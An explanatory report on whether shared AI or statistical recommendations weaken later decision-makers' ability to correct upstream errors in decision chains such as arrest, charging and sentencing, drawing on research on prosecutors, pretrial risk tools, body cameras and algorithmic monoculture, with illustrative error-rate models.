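# Does AI assistance erode compensatory human discretion in multi-stage decisions?

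## What is compensatory discretion, and how could AI assistance remove it?

Compensatory discretion is a decision-maker's use of leeway to offset an error or bias that entered a case at an earlier stage. Public bodies and hospitals make many of their decisions about people in chains. A chain is a series of decisions about one case, each made by a different person or office and each relying on the ones before. Earlier decisions are upstream and later ones downstream. In criminal justice, a police officer makes an arrest, a prosecutor chooses a charge and a judge passes sentence. In child protection, a hotline screener takes the report, an investigator visits the family and a court decides where the child will live.

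Agencies increasingly show people at these later stages the output of a statistical or AI model. One fear is that the corrections will stop if everyone in the chain receives the same advice. But people at later stages also add their own mistakes and prejudices, and a model might help them catch what an earlier colleague missed.

### One arrest, from report to sentence

In an invented case, a patrol officer finds Daniel Hale, 26, in the storeroom of a closed hardware shop late one evening. Seeing a broken lock, the officer writes that Hale forced the door and arrests him for breaking and entering, a felony. But the shop's owner had told the officer's partner that the lock failed a week earlier, and Hale had walked in to get out of the rain, which is trespass, a misdemeanor. The partner's note about the lock is on page four of the file, below an inventory of tools.

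Suppose the case now takes the route that *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline* (Shaffer, 2023) describes for felonies in North Carolina. The arresting officer picks the initial charge. A prosecutor then reviews the incident report, the criminal record and the evidence. She can keep the officer's charge, raise it, reduce it or drop the case. Prosecutors in the state dismiss more than a quarter of felony cases. If she goes ahead, she will usually offer a plea deal, since only about 2% of felony cases end in a trial. The judge may reject the deal but rarely does, although both lawyers consider what the judge would accept when they bargain.

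The prosecutor is best placed to undo the officer's mistake. If she reads page four and calls the shop's owner, she can cut the charge to trespass. If she does not, the bargaining starts from a felony, the judge receives an agreed plea in which nobody disputes the officer's account of the door, and Hale serves eight months. The conviction also goes on his record. Shaffer finds that in North Carolina a defendant's record predicts the sentence as well as the arresting charge does, so the mistake will count against Hale again if he is sentenced for another offense.

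A stage's catch rate is the share of upstream errors it corrects. Its pass-through is the share of an upstream error or disparity that remains afterward. If officers overstate the charge in 100 cases and prosecutors correct 30 of them, the catch rate is 30% and the pass-through is 70%. Neither figure includes the new errors prosecutors make in cases where the officer was right, so a high catch rate alone does not show that a stage does more good than harm.

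### Discretion at the front line

The standard account of this leeway is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). The title is Lipsky's term for agencies staffed largely by workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion in how they do the job. These workers include teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and public lawyers. Discretion here means latitude in deciding the nature, amount and quality of the benefits and sanctions that an agency provides. Lipsky argued that these workers' decisions together become the agency's policy in practice.

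Rules do not eliminate this discretion, for reasons that are also relevant to software. Some situations are too complicated to fit a set format. Others call for judgment about a particular person, and the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Discretion also supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them. Writing more rules may even increase discretion. Lipsky observed that welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could apply them only selectively.

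One of Lipsky's examples comes close to compensatory discretion. New York State had set severe mandatory sentences for drug dealers, which also applied to addicts on methadone who sold an occasional dose. Richard Kuh, a New York district attorney, charged these people with lesser crimes whose penalties seemed to fit what they had done. Kuh was correcting for a law rather than for an earlier decision in the same case, but he did so through his choice of charge, as Hale's prosecutor can.

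Staff at the Boston Housing Authority used their discretion differently. To racially integrate its housing projects, the authority had adopted a fixed rule for offering apartments. Employees stretched the rule's exceptions, coached applicants they favored and misplaced the files of others, and the plan failed. As Lipsky put it, discretion lets workers intervene on behalf of clients and also discriminate among them. A defense of discretion based on Kuh therefore also has to account for the Boston case.

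### What a correction needs

Hale's prosecutor can fix the charge only if she has some sign of the error, the authority to act on it and a reason to act.

The sign here is the partner's note. Without it, the officer's account of the door is the only one. Someone also needs time to read the note, and Lipsky cites an observer who found that one criminal court handled 72% of its cases in a minute or less. The Federal Bar Association's *Judicial Sentencing Discretion After Booker* describes the same problem one stage later, at sentencing. *Booker* is the 2005 Supreme Court ruling that widened judges' discretion by making the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. Many defendants still reach sentencing with a thin pre-sentence report, the background document a probation officer prepares, which leaves the judge little to act on. This is a practitioner's observation, offered without a claim of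 causal proof.

Officials can have less authority than they appear to. Prosecutors have a great deal, though they cannot bring a charge that the evidence will not support. Pretrial officers, who advise courts on whether to release a defendant before trial, have less. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, most of them in Virginia, where officers use a risk-scoring tool. An officer there may enter an override, a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, but must justify it to the court in writing. State guidelines also tell officers to override no more than 15% of recommendations. An override is corrective if the recommendation was wrong. If the tool were wrong in 20% of cases, an officer with perfect judgment who kept to the limit could not correct a quarter of its errors. Some officers get around the limit by describing mitigating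 circumstances to the court without entering a formal override.

A reason to act may come from conscience, professional pride or office policy, and workload can weaken all of them. Fear of blame also discourages action, though it sometimes leads people to override the tool. One pretrial officer told Riley about opposing bond for defendants charged with rape, even when the tool recommended release, so that a later crime could not be traced back to the pretrial office: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me." That officer had the authority and a strong motive to override the tool, but the motive was unrelated to whether the recommendation was wrong.

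### Fixing a file and offsetting a pattern

The broken lock is a factual error in one case, and anyone who learns the truth will agree about what the officer should have written. In a second version of the case, the officer describes the door correctly, and Hale, who is Black, has two earlier convictions for drug possession. Both convictions are accurate, but police patrol his neighborhood heavily, and a white man across town with the same habits has a clean record. The result is an unwarranted disparity, a difference in treatment between groups whose members have the same relevant risk or conduct. Hale's file contains no mistake to correct, so a prosecutor who gives his convictions less weight is acting on a belief about thousands of files.

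Shaffer illustrates the choice with three hypothetical prosecutors. The first trusts criminal records and adds the same punishment for each prior conviction, regardless of race. The second thinks a long record signals more danger in a Black defendant, and adds more punishment for Black defendants. The third thinks past discrimination has inflated Black defendants' records, and adds less for them. Only the third prosecutor offsets the bias in the records, while the first carries all of it into the new punishment but may feel no prejudice.

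Offsetting is contested because it can mean treating two people with similar files differently on account of race. *Post Hoc Interventions in Criminal Sentencing* discusses formal adjustments of this kind and finds them justified, under the norms of US anti-discrimination law, only to the extent that we are sure impermissible bias caused the gap between groups. That is hard to establish because nobody observes the underlying conduct. The same discount might correct the bias, correct too little of it or unfairly overcorrect, and Shaffer is explicit that sentencing data alone cannot settle which. A prosecutor who discounts an old conviction also seldom knows whether the prosecutor in that case had already made allowances, and so may offset the same bias twice.

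The defense is that past bias has shaped people's records, so treating those records the same way carries the bias forward. Prosecutors who are alert to bias may look harder at the details of each old conviction and never rely on race itself. Shaffer defends the practice only as a second best, and does not think anyone designing a system from scratch would choose prosecutors as the check on earlier bias.

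The distinction matters for judging a model. Stopping prosecutors from noticing broken locks is harmful by any standard, but the harm of stopping them from discounting old convictions depends on whether the discount was justified and roughly the right size.

### The worry as four claims

Hale's county now buys a model that uses the police report and the criminal record to produce a prediction and a recommendation. The prediction is an estimate of what will happen, such as a 38% chance of a new arrest within two years. The recommendation is a course of action, such as charging the felony and offering eight months. Somebody has to choose the rule that converts the prediction into the recommendation. Virginia's pretrial system uses a grid called the Praxis, which combines the defendant's risk level with the type of the current charge to produce advice to release or detain. Hale's prosecutor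 sees the model's output before she opens the file, and the judge receives the same output along with the plea.

The case against such a tool rests on four claims, and an investigator could test each of them separately.

1. Later stages do correct. If prosecutors almost never change a wrong charge, the model has little to remove. Harrington and Shaffer (2025), in *Brokers of Bias in the Criminal System*, note that prosecutors can offset disparities from policing by adjusting officers' charges, and by the account of Harrington and Shaffer (2026), in *Gatekeepers of Disparities*, individual prosecutors differ in their effect on racial gaps, so the answer may vary from desk to desk.

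2. The model's advice repeats the upstream error. Hale's model takes the officer's version of the door as fact. The Praxis uses the current charge as an input, so an inflated charge can feed straight into the advice. The result is correlated errors, errors that tend to fall on the same cases, so that a second check misses what the first missed. The claim fails where a model draws on independent evidence, such as body-camera footage.

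3. People follow the advice. Psychologists call one route to this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. It is not safe to assume. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, describe officials who defer to scores, but also officials who compensate for a score's perceived flaws, ignore it while going through the motions, or resist it outright. The Colorado caseworkers in their transcripts rarely changed a decision to fit a score.

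4. The lost corrections outweigh the new ones that the model prompts. A model that flagged the mismatch between the officer's report and the partner's note would hand the prosecutor the very sign she had missed. It might also restrain a prosecutor who would otherwise have raised the charge out of prejudice.

The balance in the fourth claim is easy to misjudge because the corrections a tool removes and the ones it adds may affect different people. In the earlier example, prosecutors working alone corrected 30 of 100 overstated charges. If they still correct 12 of those 30 with the model, and also correct 25 they would have missed, the catch rate rises from 30% to 37%. But 18 defendants who would have had a correction no longer get one, and if they come mostly from one neighborhood or one racial group, that won't be visible in the overall catch rate.

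### How a correction disappears

Hale's correction could disappear in several ways, and in most of them his prosecutor keeps her full formal discretion. One is deference, where she reads the partner's note but accepts the recommendation because she assumes it already reflects the note. A prosecutor who doesn't assume this may still accept it from fear of blame, knowing that if she reduces the charge and Hale offends again, her name will be on the override. With a tainted record, the upstream error shapes the documents she would need to detect it, as when a drafting tool turns the officer's account into a clean narrative and leaves out the note. With removed authority, the office openly limits her discretion by capping overrides, requiring a supervisor's signature for each one, or letting the recommendation take effect by default. Loss of skill takes longest, because a prosecutor who has spent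 five years approving recommended charges may no longer recognize a doubtful burglary file, and a new colleague may never have learned to.

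## Do prosecutors correct errors they inherit from police?

The best evidence on whether prosecutors correct police errors comes from North Carolina, where researchers have linked 25 years of court records to a survey of prosecutors. These studies don't involve algorithms. Some prosecutors in the state offset racial disparities that began with the police, more so in recent years, while others pass them on. In other places and earlier decades, researchers have found that prosecutors added disparities of their own.

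Almost all of this work concerns race. Court records contain the officer's charge and the final sentence but no independent account of what the defendant did, so nobody knows how often prosecutors catch mistakes like the one about Daniel Hale's broken lock. Racial gaps are easier to study because they appear across thousands of cases.

### Old convictions count for less

In July 2017, police in Alamance County arrested two men on separate charges of breaking and entering. Shaffer uses the pseudonyms Cody Helms for the white man and Darius Miles for the Black man. Each had one earlier conviction for breaking and entering and two for possessing cocaine, and each faced eight to ten months in state prison. The same prosecutor handled both cases. She reduced Miles's charge to a misdemeanor, and he received six months of probation. Helms's charge remained a felony, and he went to prison for eight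 months.

Shaffer examined about 336,000 felony cases from 2010 to 2019. Each additional low-level felony conviction raised the chance of a prison sentence by 7.2 percentage points for Black defendants and 9.0 points for white defendants with similar charges and records. Defendants without a felony record went to prison at about the same rate whatever their race, but among those with the longest records, white defendants were about 10 points more likely to go to prison. A Black defendant's old conviction still raised the chance of prison by four-fifths as much as a white defendant's, so most of any bias in the records still affected the sentence.

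Shaffer then estimates what would have happened in 2019 if the state had required equal treatment of similar files, with Black defendants going to prison at the white rate. Courts would have imprisoned 696 more Black people with felony records, an increase of 26%. The racial disparity in prison rates would have been 20% larger, with Black North Carolinians 4.6 times as likely as white ones to receive a prison sentence, up from 3.8 times. No additional Black defendants would have gone to prison if the state had instead lowered the white rate to the Black one. The estimate is a warning about race-blind charging and about any model that gives every prior conviction the same weight at the harsher rate.

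Part of the smaller penalty that Black defendants receive for a prior record looks like a correction of police errors, though a smaller penalty can have other causes. At the start of the decade, white defendants with records were 7% more likely to go to prison than similar Black defendants, and by the end they were about 21% more likely. The gap grew because of defendants whose earlier convictions were for possessing drugs or weapons, offenses that police usually find by deciding to stop someone. Prosecutors who attributed racial disparities more to bias than to differences in conduct reduced the penalty more for Black defendants. White defendants' prior convictions predict rearrest better than Black defendants' do, as one would expect if biased policing had inflated Black defendants' records. That evidence is limited, because rearrest also depends on the police.

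Prosecutors also gave less weight to Black defendants' earlier convictions for violent, sexual and property offenses, which a victim or witness usually reports, and that part of the discount barely changed over the decade. Shaffer suggests that if many of the victims were Black too, prosecutors and courts may have pressed less hard on their behalf, which would be a second bias that happens to offset the first.

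### The mandatory-prison threshold

When prosecutors discount an old conviction, they are responding to an earlier case. Harrington and Shaffer (2025) used the state's sentencing law to study how prosecutors respond to the current arrest. The law assigns points for a defendant's criminal record, with one for a misdemeanor, two for a low-level felony and more for serious felonies. Above certain totals, prison becomes mandatory for the charged offense, so a prosecutor who wants to spare the defendant prison has to reduce the charge.

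Defendants just below and just above the threshold for mandatory prison have nearly the same records, but only those above it need a lower charge to avoid the mandatory sentence. Any jump in charge reductions at the threshold therefore shows how often prosecutors reduce charges to avoid that sentence. Comparing the jump for Black and white defendants shows which group benefits more. Weak evidence might also lead to a reduced charge, but it should be about equally common on both sides of the threshold, so it should explain little of the jump.

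Black defendants were less likely than others to benefit from these reductions in the 1990s, about equally likely in the 2000s, and more likely by the late 2010s. The reversal came from the kinds of arrest that police typically initiate, not from those that usually begin with a victim's report. If prosecutors had become more lenient toward Black defendants in general, both kinds of case should have changed. Police-initiated arrests depend more on an officer's choice of whom to stop, so prosecutors seem to have grown more doubtful about that choice.

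The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Many police-initiated arrests are for drugs, and over the same years prosecutors may have become uneasy about racial disparities in drug sentences without doubting any particular officer. Sasha Indarte of the Wharton School raised two other difficulties when she discussed a 2022 draft of the Harrington and Shaffer paper. First, police may also have become less biased. Their cases against Black defendants would then have grown stronger and given prosecutors fewer grounds for a reduction, so the measured change in prosecutors' behavior would understate the true change. Second, the main results left out about 30% of cases because the records lacked the defendant's points. This happened when prosecutors dismissed the case or cut the charge to a misdemeanor, so the missing cases probably include the worst overcharging by police and the most complete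 corrections of it. Including them made the reduction in disparity larger.

### How much depends on the prosecutor

Most North Carolina offices assign cases by rotation within a unit, so defendants get their prosecutor largely by chance. Harrington and Shaffer (2026) used this to estimate each prosecutor's effect on the racial gap in incarceration. A prosecutor whose effect is one standard deviation below the average narrows the gap by 1.3 percentage points, or about 40%. Black prosecutors and Democrats narrow the gap on average, but most of the variation is among prosecutors of the same race or party.

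If the spread is roughly symmetrical, other prosecutors widen the gap by about as much. If everyone followed a recommendation, both groups' departures would disappear, and the net effect would depend on how the recommendation compared with current practice.

Some evidence also supports giving prosecutors better predictions. Harrington, Murdock and Shaffer asked 162 North Carolina prosecutors how often defendants of different ages and criminal records are later rearrested for violence, and compared their answers with what happened in their cases. The answers varied widely. Prosecutors whose beliefs were one standard deviation more accurate reduced later violent crime by 6% without imprisoning more people. A sound forecast could plausibly help prosecutors with less accurate beliefs, though the study measured existing beliefs and did not test a forecasting tool.

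### Before and after body cameras

North Carolina police began wearing body cameras in 2014, and prosecutors routinely receive the footage. In *Learning About Police Bias*, Harrington and Shaffer used the introduction of the cameras to test whether prosecutors had been correcting for slanted police reports. If they had, seeing a less filtered record of the arrest should have changed their decisions little.

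Counties adopted the cameras at different times up to 2019. Council minutes show that the arguments were mostly about money and that the rollout came, on average, more than two years after the first discussion. Harrington and Shaffer compared changes in each adopting county with changes over the same years in counties that did not yet have cameras. This method, difference-in-differences, is reliable if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the cameras. Their incarceration rates had moved in parallel before adoption.

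After adoption, the rate at which Black residents received prison sentences fell by 10.5%, while the white rate did not change significantly. The racial gap in incarceration shrank by 14%. Police arrested about 7% fewer Black people, but 96% of that decline involved charges that lead to prison less than 1% of the time, so fewer arrests explain only about one-sixth of the fall in Black incarceration. The rest came from charging, dismissal and sentencing after arrest.

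Prosecutors and judges described in interviews how footage changes a case. One prosecutor watches it on one monitor with the police report open on another. A colleague recalled an officer who had justified a stop by citing a man's "furtive movements", when the video showed the man just sitting there. A judge looked for the weaving an officer had described and saw a driver following a bend in the road.

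The five-sixths does not measure correction by prosecutors alone, because defense lawyers also receive the footage and judges sometimes see it. An officer who expects others to watch the video may also write a fairer report under the same charge, and the calculation would count that as a change after arrest. Harrington and Shaffer acknowledge a working paper on Virginia that found cameras reduced low-level arrests but had little effect on what happened to people after arrest. They point out that when police make fewer minor arrests, the remaining ones are more serious on average, which could hide a fall in incarceration.

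### Two reasons for passing bias on

Why hadn't prosecutors allowed for the slant already? Harrington and Shaffer propose two reasons. A prosecutor may hold wrong beliefs about how biased the police are, or she may take the report at face value and never ask. In simplified notation, their model makes the racial gap in her cases proportional to

D + T + αb + (1 − α)m

where D is any real racial difference in the severity of the crimes, T is the prosecutor's own prejudice, and b is the extra severity that police reports attribute to Black defendants. The share of cases in which she takes the report at face value is α. In the other cases she adjusts the report to fit her own beliefs, and m is the amount by which she overestimates the real racial difference.

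Suppose there is no real difference and the prosecutor has no prejudice, so D and T are zero. The reports overstate Black defendants' conduct by 10 units, and she accepts 60% of them as written. If her beliefs are accurate, m is zero and the gap is 6 units, a pass-through of 60%. If she wrongly believes in a real difference of 4 units, the 40% of cases where she doesn't accept the report as written add 1.6 units, and the gap is 7.6. The two problems also reinforce each other, because every slanted report she accepts pulls her beliefs toward the police version.

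To test this, Harrington and Shaffer surveyed 203 prosecutors in 2020 and linked most of them to their cases. To separate the effect of watching footage from that of experience, they used the fact that Greensboro adopted cameras in 2014 and Raleigh in 2018. A Greensboro prosecutor hired in 2014 had two more years of footage than one hired in 2016, while Raleigh prosecutors hired in those years differed only in experience. Across the sample, each additional year of footage led prosecutors to attribute 4.4 points more of racial disparities to people judging the same conduct more harshly when the defendant is Black. It also lowered by 4.5 points the share of cases in which the police report left them certain of what had happened, though that estimate is less secure. Their views on affirmative action and labor market discrimination did not shift, so a general move to the left is an unlikely explanation.

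The researchers attribute about a quarter of the cameras' effect on incarceration disparities to this learning. This figure is best read as a rough estimate because it depends on prosecutors' beliefs causing the disparities in their cases, an assumption the researchers call strong, "or, perhaps, heroic".

On average, prosecutors said the police report left them certain of the defendant's conduct in 58% of cases. Before cameras, the racial gap in incarceration was about 1.5 points wider for a prosecutor who was always certain than for one who never was, which is half of the overall 3.1-point gap. Among the third of prosecutors who trusted reports most, four more years in the job widened the gap by 1.1 points, while the gap stayed about the same among their skeptical colleagues. After cameras arrived, the gap no longer varied with trust, and it fell to the level that only the most skeptical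 prosecutors had reached before. The researchers are cautious about cause and effect because the survey came after the cases, and after many prosecutors had seen footage.

Trust in reports also mattered only for arrests that usually start with a police stop, such as those for drugs, weapons and public-order offenses. It made no difference in violent and property cases, with or without cameras, because victims and witnesses can give their own accounts. Correction therefore depended heavily on evidence that did not come from the arresting officer. Skeptical prosecutors corrected some errors without such evidence, but a skeptic who has only the report can do little more than discount reports in general, because she cannot tell which one is wrong. Hale's prosecutor can tell that the report in her case is wrong if she reads the partner's note.

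### Prosecutors who add to the gap

Much of the older research found that prosecutors made disparities worse. Between 2004 and 2009, federal prosecutors were more likely to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences against Black defendants than against white defendants in similar cases. Starr's *A good reason to do away with mandatory minimums?* (2012) traced racial disparities in federal sentences to those charges. According to Chen, Nagarathinam and Reinhart's *How Prosecutors Exacerbate Racial Disparities*, Rehavi and Starr (2014) attributed almost half of the sentencing disparity to prosecutors' initial charges.

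Chen and his co-authors studied an earlier step, when prosecutors screen arrests and decide which to pursue. They used more than 200,000 screenings in New Orleans from 1988 to 1999, where cases were assigned to screeners almost at random. Screeners were about 3 percentage points more likely to pursue a case against a Black arrestee than against a comparable white one. Among people whose cases went ahead, Black defendants received sentences about 27% longer. When the researchers counted every dropped case as a sentence of zero, the gap rose to 46%.

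The 3-point difference is the more reliable result. Trial prosecutors and judges also shaped the sentences, so the screeners cannot account for all of the 27%. The 46% comes from a calculation with logarithms. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers have to adjust the zeros, and the percentage can be quite sensitive to how they do it.

Clark (2026), in *Stacking the Charges*, studied felony cases in Cook County from 2011 to 2024 and found that prosecutors filed, on average, roughly half a charge more against Black defendants than against white ones. Conviction rates on the primary charge were about equal, at around 95%. On the additional charges, prosecutors won convictions 78% of the time against white defendants and 68% of the time against Black defendants. These rates should be similar if prosecutors required equally strong evidence for everyone, so Clark concludes that they add weaker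 charges when the defendant is Black. The gap remains when he matches defendants on the offense, judge, court and month.

This is good evidence of unequal charging, but it doesn't rule out correction later in the same case. Clark counts a dismissed charge as a failure to convict. If a prosecutor files extra charges and later drops them, the data don't show whether she was bargaining or had reconsidered. Clark also has no information on criminal history, and Shaffer's discount appears mainly among defendants with criminal records.

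The prosecutor's race can also affect convictions. Sloan's *Racial Bias by Prosecutors* (2019) studied a large American city where case assignment was as good as random. It found that assigning a prosecutor of a different race from the defendant raised the chance of conviction for property crimes by 5 percentage points. One speaker at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Examining Prosecution* (2025) described the research on racial disparities in prosecution as mixed.

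Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers hold constant. Suppose prosecutors bring mandatory-minimum charges mainly against Black defendants, and judges then apply the minimum to everyone who faces it. A study that compares people convicted of the same offense will find no disparity. In *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, Starr and Rehavi make this objection to earlier research. Comparing people with the same arrest charge reveals the disparity that prosecutors add, but still misses any that police introduced earlier.

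This cannot be the whole explanation, because Shaffer also compares defendants with similar arrests and records and finds a gap in the opposite direction. The period seems to matter more. Harrington and Shaffer used one method in one state and found that prosecutors widened disparities in the 1990s and narrowed them by the late 2010s. The New Orleans data end in 1999 and the federal data in 2009. Federal prosecutors also work differently. They dismissed only 5% of felony cases in 2019, while North Carolina prosecutors dismissed more than a quarter. The Cook County result is harder to explain by period, since Clark's data run to 2024. But Clark measures charges at the start of a case and Shaffer measures imprisonment at the end, and the same office could overcharge Black defendants and later settle for less.

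Prosecutors in at least one state therefore do correct errors they inherit from police, but prosecutors elsewhere may not. To learn what correction a model might remove, an agency has to measure what its own prosecutors do now.

### When one stage loses discretion

North Carolina's mandatory-prison law shifted discretion from judges to prosecutors, who exercised it by deciding which charge to bring. Criminologists call it hydraulic displacement when limits on one official's discretion shift it to others in the system. The effect on disparities depends on who receives the discretion. Federal mandatory minimums gave prosecutors a power they used more often against Black defendants, whereas by the late 2010s North Carolina prosecutors were using a similar power more often to spare them.

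Nguyen and Ouss (2026), in *Prosecutorial Guidelines and Courtroom Workgroups*, studied what happened when prosecutors themselves faced limits. In February 2018 Philadelphia's new district attorney, Larry Krasner, told his staff to offer shorter sentences in plea deals but set few firm numbers. In March 2019 he added targets for supervision in felony cases, with an office-wide average of no more than 18 months and a maximum of three years. Prosecutors also had to keep to the targets when a defendant rejected their offer and a judge chose the sentence. They needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the targets.

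The researchers compared felony cases in Philadelphia with those in the rest of Pennsylvania, about 45,000 in all. They left out drug cases and Philadelphia's less experienced prosecutors, because other changes in the office affected both. Before the policies, combined time in custody and on probation averaged 55 months. The first policy reduced it by about 7 months and the second by nearly 13.

Defense lawyers adjusted to both policies. Under the first, the share of cases ending in a negotiated plea, in which the defendant accepts the prosecutor's sentence, rose by 6 percentage points. Under the second, it returned to its earlier level even though the offers were more generous. Nguyen and Ouss think the firm targets made it safer to reject an offer and enter an open plea, which admits guilt but leaves the sentence to the judge, because the defense knew the prosecutor would not seek a much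 harsher sentence to punish the refusal. Early in the process, open pleas rose by 4 percentage points from a base of about 5%. That last comparison covers only Philadelphia, so other local changes could have contributed.

Some discretion moved, but the guidelines still achieved their main purpose, since sentences fell substantially. They did not narrow racial gaps, because Black and white defendants received similar reductions. The study cannot show whether drug cases would have been different.

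Philadelphia's targets bound only the prosecutors, so defense lawyers could take a case to a judge who had not adopted the targets and could form a separate view of the sentence. If a model gave the prosecutor and the judge the same recommendation, going to the judge would be less useful to the defendant, to the extent that the judge followed the recommendation.

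## How does shared advice change the error rate of a whole chain?

A shared tool can help every reviewer who uses it and still leave more errors at the end of the chain, because the reviewers start to miss the same cases. A small model with illustrative numbers shows when this happens. Real numbers have to come from studies of judges, detention officers and clinicians.

Take 100 upstream errors, such as felony charges that should have been misdemeanors. Reviewers without a tool each have a catch rate of c. If their misses are unrelated, the share of errors that survives k reviews is

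(1 − c)ᵏ

With a catch rate of 60%, one review leaves 40 errors and two leave 16.

Now every reviewer gets the same tool. It endorses a share s of the errors, meaning that its recommendation repeats the upstream mistake, and it flags the rest. Reviewers catch a share a of the errors it endorses and a share b of those it flags. The share that survives is

s(1 − a)ᵏ + (1 − s)(1 − b)ᵏ

This formula assumes that reviews are independent given the tool's output, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't make the next reviewer's miss more likely, either among the errors the tool endorsed or among those it flagged.

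Suppose the tool endorses 30 of the 100 errors and flags the other 70. Reviewers catch 20% of the endorsed errors and 90% of the flagged ones. The first reviewer then misses 24 endorsed errors and 7 flagged ones, or 31 in all, fewer than the 40 she would have missed without the tool. But the tool endorsed most of the errors she passes on, and the second reviewer sees the same endorsements. He catches about 5 of the 24 and 6 of the 7, which leaves about 20 errors, compared with 16 if neither reviewer had used the tool.

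| Number of reviews | Errors left, no tool | Errors left, one shared tool | Errors left, separate tools | Break-even s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 31 | 31 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 3 | 0.12 |

The break-even s is the largest share of errors that the shared tool can endorse before the chain does worse than it would with no tool. It roughly halves with each added review, because an endorsed error is twice as likely to get through a review as an error would be without the tool (80% against 40%). A tool that endorses 30% of errors is well below the break-even share with one reviewer but well above it with two.

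In the column for separate tools, each reviewer has a tool of the same quality, but the tools fail on unrelated cases. Two reviews then leave about 10 errors, so the harm comes from sharing the advice rather than from having it. Giving the tool to only one of the two reviewers leaves about 12. That figure optimistically assumes that an unaided person can spot the errors the tool endorses at least as easily as other errors. A police report that omits the partner's note about the lock, for example, would mislead a person as well as a model.

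The shared tool also changes which defendants are left with a wrong decision. Of the 20 errors that remain after two reviews, 19 match the tool's advice. When the tool's advice supports a wrong decision, the defendant has a 36% chance of a correction, down from 84% without the tool.

### Correct decisions that reviewers undo

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this trade-off in organizations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a polyarchy one approval is enough. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones.

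The model's chain is a hierarchy, since the officer's charge stands only if no one after him undoes it. Each added reviewer removes more errors but also undoes more correct charges. Suppose there are 900 correct charges alongside the 100 wrong ones, and each reviewer undoes 5% of the correct ones that reach them. Without a tool, two reviewers together undo about 88 correct charges.

Suppose the shared tool wrongly flags 10% of the correct charges, and reviewers undo 32% of those and 2% of the rest. Each reviewer still undoes 5% of the correct charges overall, but together the two now undo about 80, because their mistakes fall more often on the same charges. The shared tool therefore leaves 4 more wrong charges in place and spares about 7 correct ones. In this example it does net harm only if leaving a wrong felony charge in place is nearly twice as bad as reducing a correct one. Many people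 would say it is, but that judgment can't be derived from the error rates.

Sah and Stiglitz assumed that screens err independently, which is no longer true when they share a tool. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) added the cost of each evaluation and calculated how large organizations made up of these screens should be. By that reasoning, a shared tool weakens the case for a long chain. In the worked example, a third reviewer removes about 10 errors without the tool and fewer than 5 with it.

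### Counting the same evidence twice

The example assumes that reviewers catch far fewer errors when the tool's advice supports those errors. Reviewers may be deferring to the tool, or they may be showing correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest on the same evidence. Hale's prosecutor reads the officer's statement that Hale forced the door, and then a recommendation that a model produced from that statement. If she takes the recommendation as confirmation, she counts the officer's statement twice.

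Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, worked out when this mistake makes AI advice harmful. In their model, a person and an AI system each average some clues from a common pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate each source is but ignores the overlap. With simplified letters, her expected squared error is

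1/T + 2λM/T², where T = P + H + M

P measures how much anyone would know beforehand, H measures how informative the person's own evidence is, and M measures how informative the AI's evidence is. Without the AI, the person's expected error is 1/(P + H).

Suppose all three equal 1 and the overlap is 80%. Her error is 0.50 alone and 0.51 with the AI if she ignores the overlap, so a system as well informed as she is makes her slightly less accurate. If she allowed properly for the overlap, her error would fall to 0.47. With an overlap of only 20%, it would fall to 0.38 even if she ignored the overlap.

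Amin and colleagues prove that in this model the AI always helps when the overlap is below one half. Above one half, it helps only if M is greater than (2λ − 1)(P + H). In the example that threshold is 1.2, so the AI would need to be 20% better informed than the person. They also find that if the AI keeps improving and people never learn to allow for the overlap, the AI alone eventually does better than the person it advises.

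These theorems cover one decision-maker with well-behaved errors, and they don't measure the overlap in real work. But they give a reason to worry more about a prosecutor who gets a score based on the police report than about one who gets a summary of body-camera footage she had no time to watch. A chain could make the double counting worse, because the judge sees the report, the recommendation and the prosecutor's decision to keep the charge, and may not realize that all three are based on one officer's account.

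### When each firm is right to adopt

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), the source of the best-known result, models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

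Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt even though they would make better hires on average if neither did. The proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the runner-up on that list. The firm that chooses second then does better with a fresh opinion than with the second name on a shared list.
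- The firm that chooses second does better if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, since that firm is more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

The argument starts with an algorithm at a specific level of accuracy. When one firm uses it, the other does equally well by adopting it or by keeping its own evaluator. By the second condition, a firm that keeps its own evaluator does better if its rival does the same. Both firms would therefore do better if neither used the algorithm than if both did. But if the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, each firm is better off adopting it whatever the other does.

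The loss from sharing advice can be small. In one example with three candidates, sharing makes the hires worth about 4% less. In a simulation with three firms, it lowers the average value per firm from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors, and under another a firm can gain by using its rival's ranking. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the human evaluators, both firms should use it.

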